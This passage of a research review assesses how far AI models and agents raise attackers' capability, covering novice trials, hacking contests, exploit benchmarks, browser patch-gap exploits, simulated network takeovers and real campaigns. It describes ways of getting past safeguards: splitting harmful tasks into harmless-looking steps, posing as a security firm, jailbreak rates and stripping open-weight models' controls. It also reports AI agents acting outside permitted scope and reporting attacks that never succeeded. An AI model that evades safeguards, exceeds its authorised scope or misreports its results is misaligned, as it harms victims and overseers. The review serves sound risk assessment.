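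The models were newer than those in the trial, and the way people used them had also changed. A chatbot suggests a command, but its user has to type it in, read the result and decide what to tell the chatbot next. A beginner can make a mistake at any of these steps, such as leaving out an important error message, whereas an agent does them all itself.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that script kiddies no longer have to rely on other people's exploits, because Claude Code can write and run one on demand. They think it reasonable to assume that novices can exploit many unpatched systems now or will be able to very soon. The main remaining obstacle they mention is installing and running Claude Code, which a chatbot can help with.

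The rerun had no participants, though, so it measures capability and not uplift. RAND's researchers knew the challenges and could recognise a process that had stopped responding. A novice might not notice the problem, or might stop the agent just before it succeeded. The rerun also changed both the models and the way of using them, so it can't show how much each contributed.

Still, the rerun is quite good evidence about these particular challenges. In the original trial, people almost never completed the harder chains without AI, so the baseline is close to zero. If a novice can start the agent and leave it alone, the uplift on those chains would be close to the agent's own success rate. That assumption is untested, but it is much smaller than it would have been for a chatbot.

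The result is harder to extend to real attacks because the challenges had known solutions and nobody was defending the systems. Sperisen and colleagues say that future tests probably need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, since agents may soon solve everything in the simpler tests. They also saw one model use progress that another had left on a target, so at least one model's time and cost were lower than they would have been on a fresh target.

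In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) reran the reverse-engineering study in a similar way, with more safeguards. They ran nine models five times on each of the two programs and scored the answers on the same seven points of understanding as the human answers. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Kimi K3 each scored no more than one point below the top human group on both programs, according to a statistical test designed to rule out a larger shortfall.

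This result also measures capability, but it affects how to interpret the earlier one. In the original study, AI brought novices up to the level of experts. Two years later, the best models reached about that level or higher with no human analyst, so a novice who added nothing could do as well as an expert on these two small programs.

### Students and agents in the same contest

Competitions allow a direct comparison between people using a model and the same model working alone. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 participants in a 24-hour university CTF with 17 new challenges. The students had an assistant running three Claude models. Four autonomous agents using the same three models attempted the same challenges.

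The best agent scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost about $95. Claude Code scored 4,600, which would have been third. Both used Sonnet 4.5, which the students could also use, so a better model can't explain their lead over most teams.

Judging by the chat logs, the students may have done poorly because they relied on the assistant with little scrutiny. They typically pasted back a command's result 23 seconds after the assistant suggested the command, and they reviewed and rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions. An expert who read some of the logs thought these students were doing little more than passing text between the model and the computer. Some of the weakest teams kept pasting in the whole challenge and asking for another answer, which worked even less often than novices' usual approach.

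The comparison isn't perfectly fair to the students, because each agent had up to three attempts at a challenge and the students may have spent much of the 24 hours asleep or working without the assistant. The agents' scores also depended heavily on the model, with the winning design falling from 4,900 points to 1,100 when it ran on the older and smaller Haiku 3.5.

Experience with AI seemed to make up for some lack of hacking knowledge. Among students with little CTF expertise but a lot of AI expertise, 64% had middling or high scores, while 85% of those with neither solved at most one challenge. However, the first group was tiny, with percentages that fit a group of 11 people. Tang and colleagues also measured AI expertise by how many security challenges a person had previously solved with AI, so a high rating for AI expertise partly reflects practice at this kind of task. The study had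 no comparison group without AI, so it can't show how much the assistant improved anyone's results.

Agents had come close to strong human players about a year earlier. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* describes an April 2025 contest in which five of eight AI teams solved 19 of 20 challenges. The best AI team finished just outside the top 20 of 403 human teams. The two contests had different challenges and opponents, so their rankings don't measure how fast agents improved.

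### What refusals cost the user

About half of the AI users in RAND's trial had a model refuse to answer at least one question. Of these, 40% needed three or more follow-up messages, or about 16 of the roughly 78 people with AI access. Aguirre and colleagues say the refusals made participants less efficient. But the trial had no group whose models never refused, so it can't show how many more people would have finished without refusals.

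Refusals seem to affect people who are new to AI most. In the university contest, 91% of the refusals and similar errors occurred in the chats of people with little or no AI experience, who made up just over half of the participants. One of them had asked the assistant for the target's social security number. The autonomous agents didn't have these problems on the same challenges.

One likely reason is that agents and experienced users request one small technical step at a time. Che and colleagues tested this by splitting harmful tasks into harmless-looking steps and giving them to ten models. The models rarely refused, even though they identified the safety concerns when tested on that separately. The researchers did the splitting themselves, which a real script kiddie would have to work out or get from somewhere else.

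Refusals may therefore stop some complete beginners, at least for a while, and only delay most other people. An attacker can also switch to a model that refuses less, so a trial with well-guarded commercial models gives a reasonable estimate of the uplift from those models but probably underestimates what AI in general could add.

### Experienced testers with an agent

The clearest positive result comes from a trial of people who already knew how to attack a network. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, recruited 40 penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. They matched the testers into 20 pairs by experience and randomly chose which member of each pair could use AI. Only two testers were in the lowest category of experience, and both had worked on practical projects.

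Each tester had eight hours to attack a private copy of the same simulated company network. Testers could reach only its outer zone at first, and the other three zones were behind a firewall. The AI users had Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model that the researchers chose partly because it seldom refused requests during authorised tests. Experts scored each weakness a tester demonstrated, from 1 point for obtaining minor information to 8 for taking over a machine completely.

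| | With AI | Without AI | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 | – |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | – |
| Average number of weaknesses | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Found weaknesses in the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Tested systems outside the permitted area | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The AI user had the higher score in 18 of the 20 pairs, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. But a tester without AI had the highest score overall, earning almost 30% of that group's points. The testers without AI also found 16 weaknesses that nobody with AI found, including one critical one. AI seems to have greatly improved ordinary testers' results without making the best testers unnecessary.

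The difference in how many people reached the internal network probably matters most to an attacker, because a company's valuable data is usually there. The agent working alone found more weaknesses than the average AI user but never reached that network. Yu and colleagues think this suggests that people and AI can achieve more together than either can alone.

A single run is weak evidence for that. Seven of the 20 testers with AI also failed to reach the internal network, so an equally good agent would fail about a third of the time. The recordings are stronger evidence. Twelve of the 13 AI users who got in did so through the same application, while the agent kept working on a different one. One of the 12 had also started on the agent's application but switched when progress stalled. Another tester's AI reported that it had run out of options, but found a way in after the tester told it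 to keep looking. A third tester accepted a similar report and stopped.

The AI users also acted outside the permitted area much more often, with 505 recorded actions against 8 in the other group, although four people took 87% of them. A company paying for a test has good reason to worry about this. A criminal has no permitted area to respect, but careless scanning could still reveal the attack.

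The AI also made reports less reliable. The experts rejected 25.5% of the weaknesses claimed by people with AI, compared with about 19% of those claimed by people without it. Some rejected claims described an attack as successful when nobody had completed it. An attacker would usually discover such a mistake soon, because the next step wouldn't work.

### Whether novices or experts gain more

The studies with some form of random assignment, together with Meta's, give the following picture.

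| Study | AI used | Gain for novices | Gain for more skilled people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Chatbot from 2024 | 22% more phases, not significant | 6% fewer phases, not significant |
| Basque and colleagues | Assistant, mostly 2024 models | About 98% faster understanding | No significant change |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Chatbots from 2025 | 18 points on the easiest chain | 5 points on the easiest chain |
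| Che and colleagues | Code from mid-2025 models | 0.88 more steps | Not tested |
| Yu and colleagues | Agent from 2026 | Not tested | About 2.5 times the average score |

With chatbots and assistants, novices gained more than skilled people in all three studies that tested both, though two of the differences are weak. This makes sense if the AI mostly supplied knowledge that experts already had. But an agent helped the penetration testers a great deal despite their experience, perhaps because it could do hours of routine work for them as well as answer questions.

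The length of an attack can also change whether novices or experts gain more from AI, because an attack succeeds only if every step does. In an invented example, AI raises a novice's chance of completing each step from 50% to 70%, and an expert's from 90% to 95%. The novice gains more on a one-step attack, but over ten steps the novice's chance of success rises from about 0.1% to 3%, while the expert's rises from about 35% to 60%.

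| Steps in the attack | Novice without AI | Novice with AI | Expert without AI | Expert with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6% | 24% | 66% | 81% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3% | 35% | 60% |

On the short attack, the novice gains 18 points and the expert 16. On the long one, the novice gains only 3 points and the expert 25, although the AI gives the same help at each step. Studies that use short tasks or count single steps will therefore tend to find larger gains for novices, while studies that use long tasks may find larger gains for experts. In RAND's trial, the harder chains were apparently so long or difficult that nobody in either group had much chance of completing them.

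The word "novice" also covers very different people. The novices in the reverse-engineering study had two years of experience on average, and those in Meta's study were technical employees of a software company, so neither group closely resembles a beginner who has just downloaded Metasploit.

Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests and sells training, has published figures that seem to show experts gaining more from AI than beginners. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day contest between 120 teams using AI agents and 958 teams without AI. Elite teams with AI completed challenges 312% faster than elite teams without it, while low-ranked teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable teams without it.

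The best teams gained most from AI in speed, but the advantage in the number of challenges solved was larger among lower-ranked teams. Across all active teams, those with AI had a solve rate 3.2 times as high as those without. Among the top 5%, the ratio was 1.7, with teams with AI solving 27% of challenges and the others 16%.

Neither comparison shows what AI caused, because the teams chose whether to use it, and those that set up an agent may already have been more motivated or skilled. Sorting teams by final rank can also skew the comparison. If AI lifted a team of beginners into the middle of the table, that team no longer counts as low-ranked, and the low-ranked AI teams that remain are the ones it didn't help. The headline's claim about rookies doesn't follow from these figures. Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that companies should keep training their staff.

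The evidence lacks a trial that randomly assigns complete beginners to work with or without a 2026 agent. It might not need to be large. If 2 of 40 beginners finished one of RAND's harder chains without AI and 20 of 40 finished it with an agent, the difference would be obvious. If most of the beginners with an agent still failed, the recordings would show where they got stuck, and Sperisen and colleagues' conclusion about script kiddies would look premature.

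## Agents that write exploits on their own

RAND's rerun used practice challenges with known solutions. Browsers and operating systems are much harder targets because their makers have spent decades adding protections that keep flaws from being exploited. A script gets past those protections only if a person has already worked out how. Several tests from 2026 measured whether agents can work it out themselves and how much that costs.

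### From a crash to running code

CyberGym and similar tests count a crash as a success. A crash is little use to most attackers, since it only stops the program. To run commands on the machine, an attacker has to use the bug behind the crash to control precisely what the program reads, changes and does next.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) splits this work into 16 steps and tests nine models on 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome that runs the JavaScript in web pages. V8 has a sandbox, a closed-off area of memory meant to contain the damage if a flaw is exploited. The table shows how many flaws four of the models reached each stage on.

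| Stage | Steps | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the faulty code | 2 | 41 | 41 | 41 | 38 |
| Trigger the flaw | 3 | 37 | 27 | 24 | 13 |
| Gain control inside the sandbox | 4 | 35 | 13 | 12 | 3 |
| Gain control outside the sandbox | 5 | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Redirect the program | 1 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Run the attacker's own code | 1 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

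Each agent received a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, but no working exploit. It had three tries of 300 turns, each turn being one round of reasoning plus one use of a tool. A flaw counted towards a stage if any of the three tries completed at least one of that stage's steps. Lee and Brumley left V8's protections on and had a program check every step. The program rearranged the memory between checks, so an exploit that had only copied an address got no credit.

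All eight publicly available models could usually reach the faulty code, which takes little more than reading the patch, but none of them exploited a flaw to run its own code in this set-up. GPT-5.5 did so for one flaw, at a cost of $17.80, when it worked inside Codex, OpenAI's agent software. Mythos Preview, which the public could not use, did so for 18 flaws. The failed attempts did not cluster at the 300-turn limit, so the weaker models probably lacked skill and not just time.

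Write-ups of some of these flaws were online, and the models may have trained on them. Lee and Brumley can't rule this out, but the agents they watched seemed to recall general techniques, as a human specialist would, rather than finished exploits. Copying would not easily explain one case, in which Mythos Preview exploited a flaw by a route that Lee and the original exploit's developer had privately discussed and rejected as too complicated to work reliably.

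ExploitBench doesn't test everything an attacker needs to do. The agents start from a known flaw, so they don't have to find one. The benchmark also doesn't test whether an exploit would still work on a slightly different version of the browser, get past security software, or do anything useful once it runs.

Mythos Preview's 123 tries cost an average of $204 each, or about $25,000 in total. That is roughly $1,400 for each flaw it fully exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for any one of these flaws. The bounty gives some idea of how scarce the skill has been, though it isn't the same as the cost of writing an exploit.

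### With the protections on and off

ExploitGym covers far more flaws under easier conditions. Of its 898 flaws, 520 are in ordinary programs and software libraries, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. Wang and colleagues gave each agent the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and allowed one two-hour attempt. They first ran the tasks with the standard protections off, then turned the protections on and repeated every task that an agent had solved.

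| Model | Flaws exploited, protections off | Still exploited, protections on | Average cost of an attempt | Total cost per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | not reported | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | $34.55 | about $260 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | $25.43 | about $420 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | $21.76 | about $1,300 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | $6.39 | about $1,430 |

The last column divides the cost of all 898 attempts by the number of exploits with protections off. GPT-5.5's successful attempts cost $23 each, but an attacker who can't tell in advance which attempts will succeed also has to pay for the failures. The model with the lowest cost per attempt has the highest figure in this column.

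Ordinary protections stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 82% of GPT-5.5's. These agents still got past the protections dozens of times, including in the Linux kernel, whereas the AEG system of 2011 was not designed to defeat such protections at all.

The success rates look low partly because some of the flaws can't be exploited. Wang and colleagues told Epoch AI that they thought 60% to 70% of the flaws would let an attacker run code with the protections off. If the figure is 65%, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the exploitable flaws. It also kept finding new exploits when the researchers extended its time to six hours, while Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes.

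Both tests give the agent a flaw to exploit, and in a real attack finding one can be much of the work. But the agents in ExploitGym often found another flaw themselves. GPT-5.5 broke into 210 targets, 90 of them through a flaw other than the one in the task. Agents that did this had usually noticed a more useful flaw in nearby code. Occasionally an agent gave up on its assigned flaw and searched the program for a new one. The test doesn't count these cases as successes, but they would be just as useful to an attacker. Some of the software was old, though, so a model may have already known about its other flaws rather than discovered them.

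### Whether the claims about Mythos were overstated

Anthropic said in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was a leap both in finding flaws and in exploiting them. Some sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 did about as well and had been released without catastrophe. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and reached a different conclusion about each skill.

One analysis combined about fifteen exploit tests into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 scored about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Sceptics had reason to doubt the evidence they had seen, because some early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview and others used tests on which both models were already close to the maximum score.

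The evidence on finding flaws is weaker than it first appears. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, according to Epoch AI. But Anthropic was offering defenders up to $100 million in free use of its models at the time, so older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview.

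So models had been good at finding flaws for a while, but their ability to write exploits improved suddenly. Writing exploits is also the job for which scripted tools depend most on people.

OpenAI reports that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 42.4% on ExploitGym. If OpenAI ran the test in the same way, that would be about 380 flaws, compared with 157 for Mythos Preview.

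GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but it scored 39.0% when OpenAI tested it on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. The model may have remembered something about the older flaws. The newer ones may also be harder, or include some that nobody can exploit, whereas the original 41 were all known or strongly suspected to be exploitable. Whatever the reason, 39% is the better guide to how the model would do on a flaw that became public last month.

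### Firefox fixes that had not yet shipped

Mozilla develops its Firefox browser in public, so anyone can read a security fix in the published code before the version that contains it reaches users. Security researchers call this delay the patch gap. Mozilla describes such fixes as ordinary improvements and gives no details of the flaw.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested for Epoch AI whether an open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, could exploit flaws after their fixes became public but before the fixes shipped. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the model received a version of Firefox, a few simple tools, everything public up to that version's release date, and an instruction to look for unshipped fixes. It then worked alone, picking out the fixes that mattered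 for security and choosing which flaws to use.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six browser versions that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26, 2026. Each time, it built a web page that sends the attacker a file from the computer of anyone who opens the page, even if they don't click on anything. The file could contain saved passwords or the cookies that keep somebody logged in to a website. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12.

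The six successes aren't independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions all combined a flaw from the patch gap with the same unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27, so the next exploit should be harder to build. The researchers also spent about $100,000 on similar attacks on Chrome, and none worked, so the result applies to only one browser so far. They don't treat the failures as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger model might succeed.

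The $1,000 figure also leaves out preparation. All the work on Firefox, including early experiments and a realistic offline environment to practise in, cost more than $100,000, or about $17,000 for each of the six exploits. An attacker might need only part of this and could reuse the environment for every later version of Firefox.

A scripted tool could have attacked these versions only after a person had spotted the flaw, understood it and found a way past the browser's protections. By then the fix may have reached most users. The 2008 patch-based system automated part of this work, but only for patches that added an input check. GLM-5.3 had to find the relevant patches among ordinary code changes and then combine several stages into one attack.

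The finished web page, however, is a script. Anyone with a copy could put it online without a model or any skill, and it would keep working on each computer until the owner updated Firefox.

This affects the attackers in Allodi and colleagues' model, who keep using old exploits until a new one would pay for itself. If each victim brings in $1 (an invented figure), a $1,000 Firefox exploit pays for itself after 1,000 victims, and Firefox has about 200 million users. The attacker would have to work quickly, since Mozilla now ships an update every week, and would still need a way to get people to open the page carrying the exploit.

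Stronger models had already done similar things. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built exploits that run code for eight of them. The Decoder reports that the first was ready within an hour of the patch's publication, 18 days before the fixed version shipped. Opus 4.8 built two exploits from the same patches, and Opus 4.6 built one. Mythos Preview also built eight exploits from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft does not publish. Each of these eight gives an ordinary user full control of the machine.

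GLM-5.3 also learned the skill differently from Mythos Preview. Z.ai deliberately let the model practise security tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Its success is therefore not evidence that a model can write browser exploits without exploit-specific training.

### What an exploit costs

Anthropic spent about $4,000 to get two Firefox exploits from Opus 4.6, InfoQ (2026) reported in March. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe one of the exploits and note that it worked only in a test setting.

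| Test | Model | Computing cost per exploit | What the agent started with | Protections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, March 2026 | Opus 4.6 | about $2,000 | Known flaws | Test setting |
| ExploitGym | GPT-5.5 | about $260 | A flaw and an input that triggers it | Off |
| ExploitBench | Mythos Preview | about $1,400 | A flaw and its patch | On |
| Firefox patch gap | GLM-5.3 | about $1,000 | Public code, including the fixes | On |

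The exploits in the table do different things, so the prices are only roughly comparable. For instance, those in ExploitGym and ExploitBench run the attacker's code, while GLM-5.3's web pages read files. But GLM-5.3 cost about half as much per exploit as Opus 4.6 had seven months earlier, even though it had to find the flaws itself and exploit a browser with its protections on.

Comparing these prices with the cost of human work takes some guessing. RAND's older study found a median time of 22 days to develop an exploit. If those were full working days, the labor would cost $8,800 at the $50 an hour that Fang and colleagues assumed. The real figure is probably higher, because few people who can write exploits for modern browsers would work for that rate. The prices in the table also exclude the wages of the researchers who set up the targets and checked the results.

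The fact that an agent can do the work may matter more than the price. Previously, someone with $1,000 and no skill at writing exploits had to buy one or wait for a free one.

### Attacks on whole networks

An exploit usually gets an attacker into one program or machine, but the valuable data may be several machines away. To measure how well agents carry out the rest of the attack, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to take over from start to finish.

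Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, as did GPT-5.5, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 and was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

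AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the first of these results a step up in a field already moving fast. But the range had few defences, and the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on cyber security. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted way in, so an agent has to find one that the designers didn't intend. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026), both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every completed run.

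GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

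The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. No security team was watching the network or responding to the attack. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had planned.

That mistake makes it harder to judge whether the models would have got in from the intended starting point. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest that the network was not simply easy, and if Sol had the same extra access, the access can't have been enough by itself. Twelve successes on one network show that the model is reliable on that network, but trying it on twelve different networks would have better tested how often it can break into companies in general.

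The missing security team may be the most important of these conditions. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compares the model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on short exercises. The score for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% to 100%, but the score for avoiding detection barely changed, from 51% to 52%. An attack that takes five hours on an unwatched network might end in the first hour on one with good monitoring, but neither test can show how often that would happen.

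Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra has reached its "Critical" level, which it reserves for models that can either develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Irregular's finding suggests that the model has not reached this level, unless the two companies mean different things by "hardened", which seems quite likely.

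### Who can use the models

None of this helps an attacker who can't use the model. The table lists the main models in these tests by who can use them.

| Model | Who can use it | What stands in an attacker's way |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Organisations that Anthropic selects | Getting access at all |
| GPT-5.5 | The public | OpenAI's filters |
| GPT-6 Astra | Paying ChatGPT customers and software developers | Filters, refusals and stricter rules for risky accounts |
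| GLM-5.3 | Anyone | Very little |

IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* reports that Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a few major technology companies when it announced the model. The model's results therefore show what was possible in the spring of 2026, but they are almost no evidence of what ordinary criminals could do at the time.

The scores of OpenAI's models also overstate what a customer would get. GPT-5.5 wrote its 120 exploits in ExploitGym with the filters off, under a programme for approved researchers. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's normal filters back on and used ordinary instructions, the model wrote none. In 88.2% of cases, the filters stopped it before it used any tools.

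People can try to trick a model into helping. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of such tricks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. But one answer is rarely enough for an exploit. GPT-5.5's successful attempts in ExploitGym took an average of 257 calls to the model, and the filters can block any of them.

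Users of open-weight models, however, can remove the safety controls, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) points out. Z.ai at first limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners. By the autumn, Ament and colleagues could use it through ordinary commercial providers, none of which blocked or refused any of their requests. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, but a criminal could make the same claim.

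*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, and has an interest in making it look careless, but Epoch AI's experience agrees with their findings.

How long unskilled attackers wait for a capability therefore depends largely on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index to estimate a gap of 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3.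 The two estimates use different tests and models, so they don't show that the gap has started to widen again.

Progress within one family of models has been just as fast. GLM-5.1 exploited four of ExploitGym's 898 flaws, and none with the protections on. GLM-5.3, tested less than six months later, exploited six releases of a real browser. If downloadable models stay 6 to 7 months behind the leading ones, one that hacks as well as GPT-6 Astra will be available by about April 2027. AISI would be able to test it without switching off its safeguards.

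## What AI has added to real attacks

Records of real attacks have no comparison group, because nobody can rerun the same attack without AI. The next best approach is to separate what the AI did in each case from what scripted tools did, then ask how far the attacker could have got with the tools alone.

### Old tools and more victims

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes how a low-skilled, Russian-speaking person or small group broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18, 2026. The attacker looked for firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet and tried commonly reused passwords on them. Amazon's investigators did not see the attacker exploit any FortiGate vulnerability.

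The attacker used free tools for much of the work inside the victims' networks, including a port scanner, a vulnerability scanner and Meterpreter, which comes with Metasploit. AI services from at least two companies supplied attack plans and wrote many small programs for use alongside these tools, such as one that sorted the settings stolen from firewalls. The attacker once gave an AI service a map of a victim's network, including passwords, and asked how to reach the remaining machines.

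A script could have guessed the passwords, and the Hanover intruder of 1986 guessed his by hand. AWS thinks an operation of this size would previously have required a much larger and more skilled team. Nobody can check that, but one person without AI would have needed a long time to write so many programs.

Even with AI, this attacker was still bad at using exploits. The attacker's notes mention several catalogued flaws, but most attempts failed because the victim had installed the patch, had closed the port or was running a version without the flaw. The attacker couldn't compile custom exploits or work out why one had failed, and moved on to easier victims. In SaferAI's terms, the AI mostly provided volume uplift.

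Someone using agents might have got further, because an agent can read its own error messages. CyberInsider reports that another criminal, whom Google tracked, built and launched a large password-stealing operation in under six hours. The criminal's agents managed the scans and fixed errors as they went.

A far more capable attacker also used AI largely to save labour. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The group got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for legitimate security firms. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Across two examples,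 Claude worked for 3 to 10 hours in total and the operators for 7 to 30 minutes.

According to Anthropic, the attackers' infrastructure "relied overwhelmingly on open source penetration testing tools", such as network scanners and password crackers. The attackers could still have used some new exploit code. In one example, Claude found a flaw in a victim's system, wrote a payload for it and tested the exploit before a person approved the attack. But Anthropic also says the campaign made little use of advanced exploit development.

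A state group could have hired people to run the same tools, so the main gain from AI was probably that a few operators could attack more targets at once. It's unclear whether AI made each attack more likely to succeed, since nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations a human team would have broken into. Claude's results also included passwords that didn't work and public information presented as important discoveries, so the operators had to check them.

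### Attacks that start from a patch

People still approved the attacks in Anthropic's case. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on November 16, 2026, describes what Google's analysts believe is the first attack that AI ran from start to finish.

The analysts found the system, which they call exploit_agent, on a server that its operators had left exposed. Riley (2026) explains in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that the system continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch. When a change seemed to reveal a flaw, the system wrote an exploit and launched it. It used several leading models and others that ran locally, which no AI company can switch off. The stolen data suggested that the operators, who wrote comments in Russian, were mostly interested in French media, entertainment and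 education websites.

Scripts did other parts of the job. The same server held programs for guessing passwords and for installing webshells, which let an intruder keep running commands on a web server. One program deleted rival attackers' webshells. Some of the stolen data could have come from guessed passwords rather than the AI's exploits, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) doesn't give the number of victims or the share of exploits that worked.

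Without AI, these attackers would have had to study each patch themselves, pay someone who could, or wait for a public exploit. So exploit_agent is the clearest sign so far that AI has replaced the human exploit writer in a real attack, as GLM-5.3 did for Firefox in the laboratory. Google's analysts think attackers may find it more efficient to use language models on patched flaws than on zero-days, because a patch limits how much code there is to examine.

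AI may also have saved time in a larger campaign. In late August 2026, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut print servers as zero-days. After the flaws became public, security researchers used language models to write working exploits within a day. Riley reports that a campaign seen four days after disclosure, which hit hundreds of organisations, is also thought to have used exploits built with language models. Four days is fast compared with RAND's median of 22 days, but the people behind the campaign may have been able to copy an exploit from the first attackers or the researchers.

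In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group also reported the first zero-day exploit it believes was developed with AI. Criminals had planned to use it on a large scale, and Google may have stopped them by finding it first.

Other attackers have used AI for smaller tasks. One used CAIRN, a free system of cooperating agents, while breaking into the network of an American aerospace organisation. Another used a modified version of PentAGI, a similar tool, to scan organisations across Asia for vulnerabilities. Because both tools are free, the attackers didn't need to train a model or build an agent from scratch.

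### What 12 malware samples can show

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) is much less alarming. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 samples of malicious software with some link to AI. Only 12 (3%) appeared on the computers of customers using its endpoint security product. The others were mostly demonstrations by researchers, files that companies used to test their defences, and ordinary malware with an AI company's name on it.

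This is good evidence that attackers use much less AI malware than public collections of it suggest, but it is weak evidence about exploitation.

The first is the age of the data. Unit 42 published the analysis in August 2026, but its data on customers' computers cover only December 2024 to June 2025, before all the attacks described above and before models could write browser exploits.

Unit 42 also counted malware files, and an exploit may not leave one. The attacker in Amazon's case logged in to more than 600 firewalls with passwords, which would not have added to the count. An attacker who gets in with an AI-written exploit may then install conventional malware.

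The 3% is a share of samples, so it doesn't measure how common AI is in attacks either. One of the 12, a fake recipe application, turned up at more than 50 organisations, while hundreds of the other samples reached none. Unit 42 searched for exact copies of the 405 files, so it would have missed any slightly different versions that an AI system wrote for each victim.

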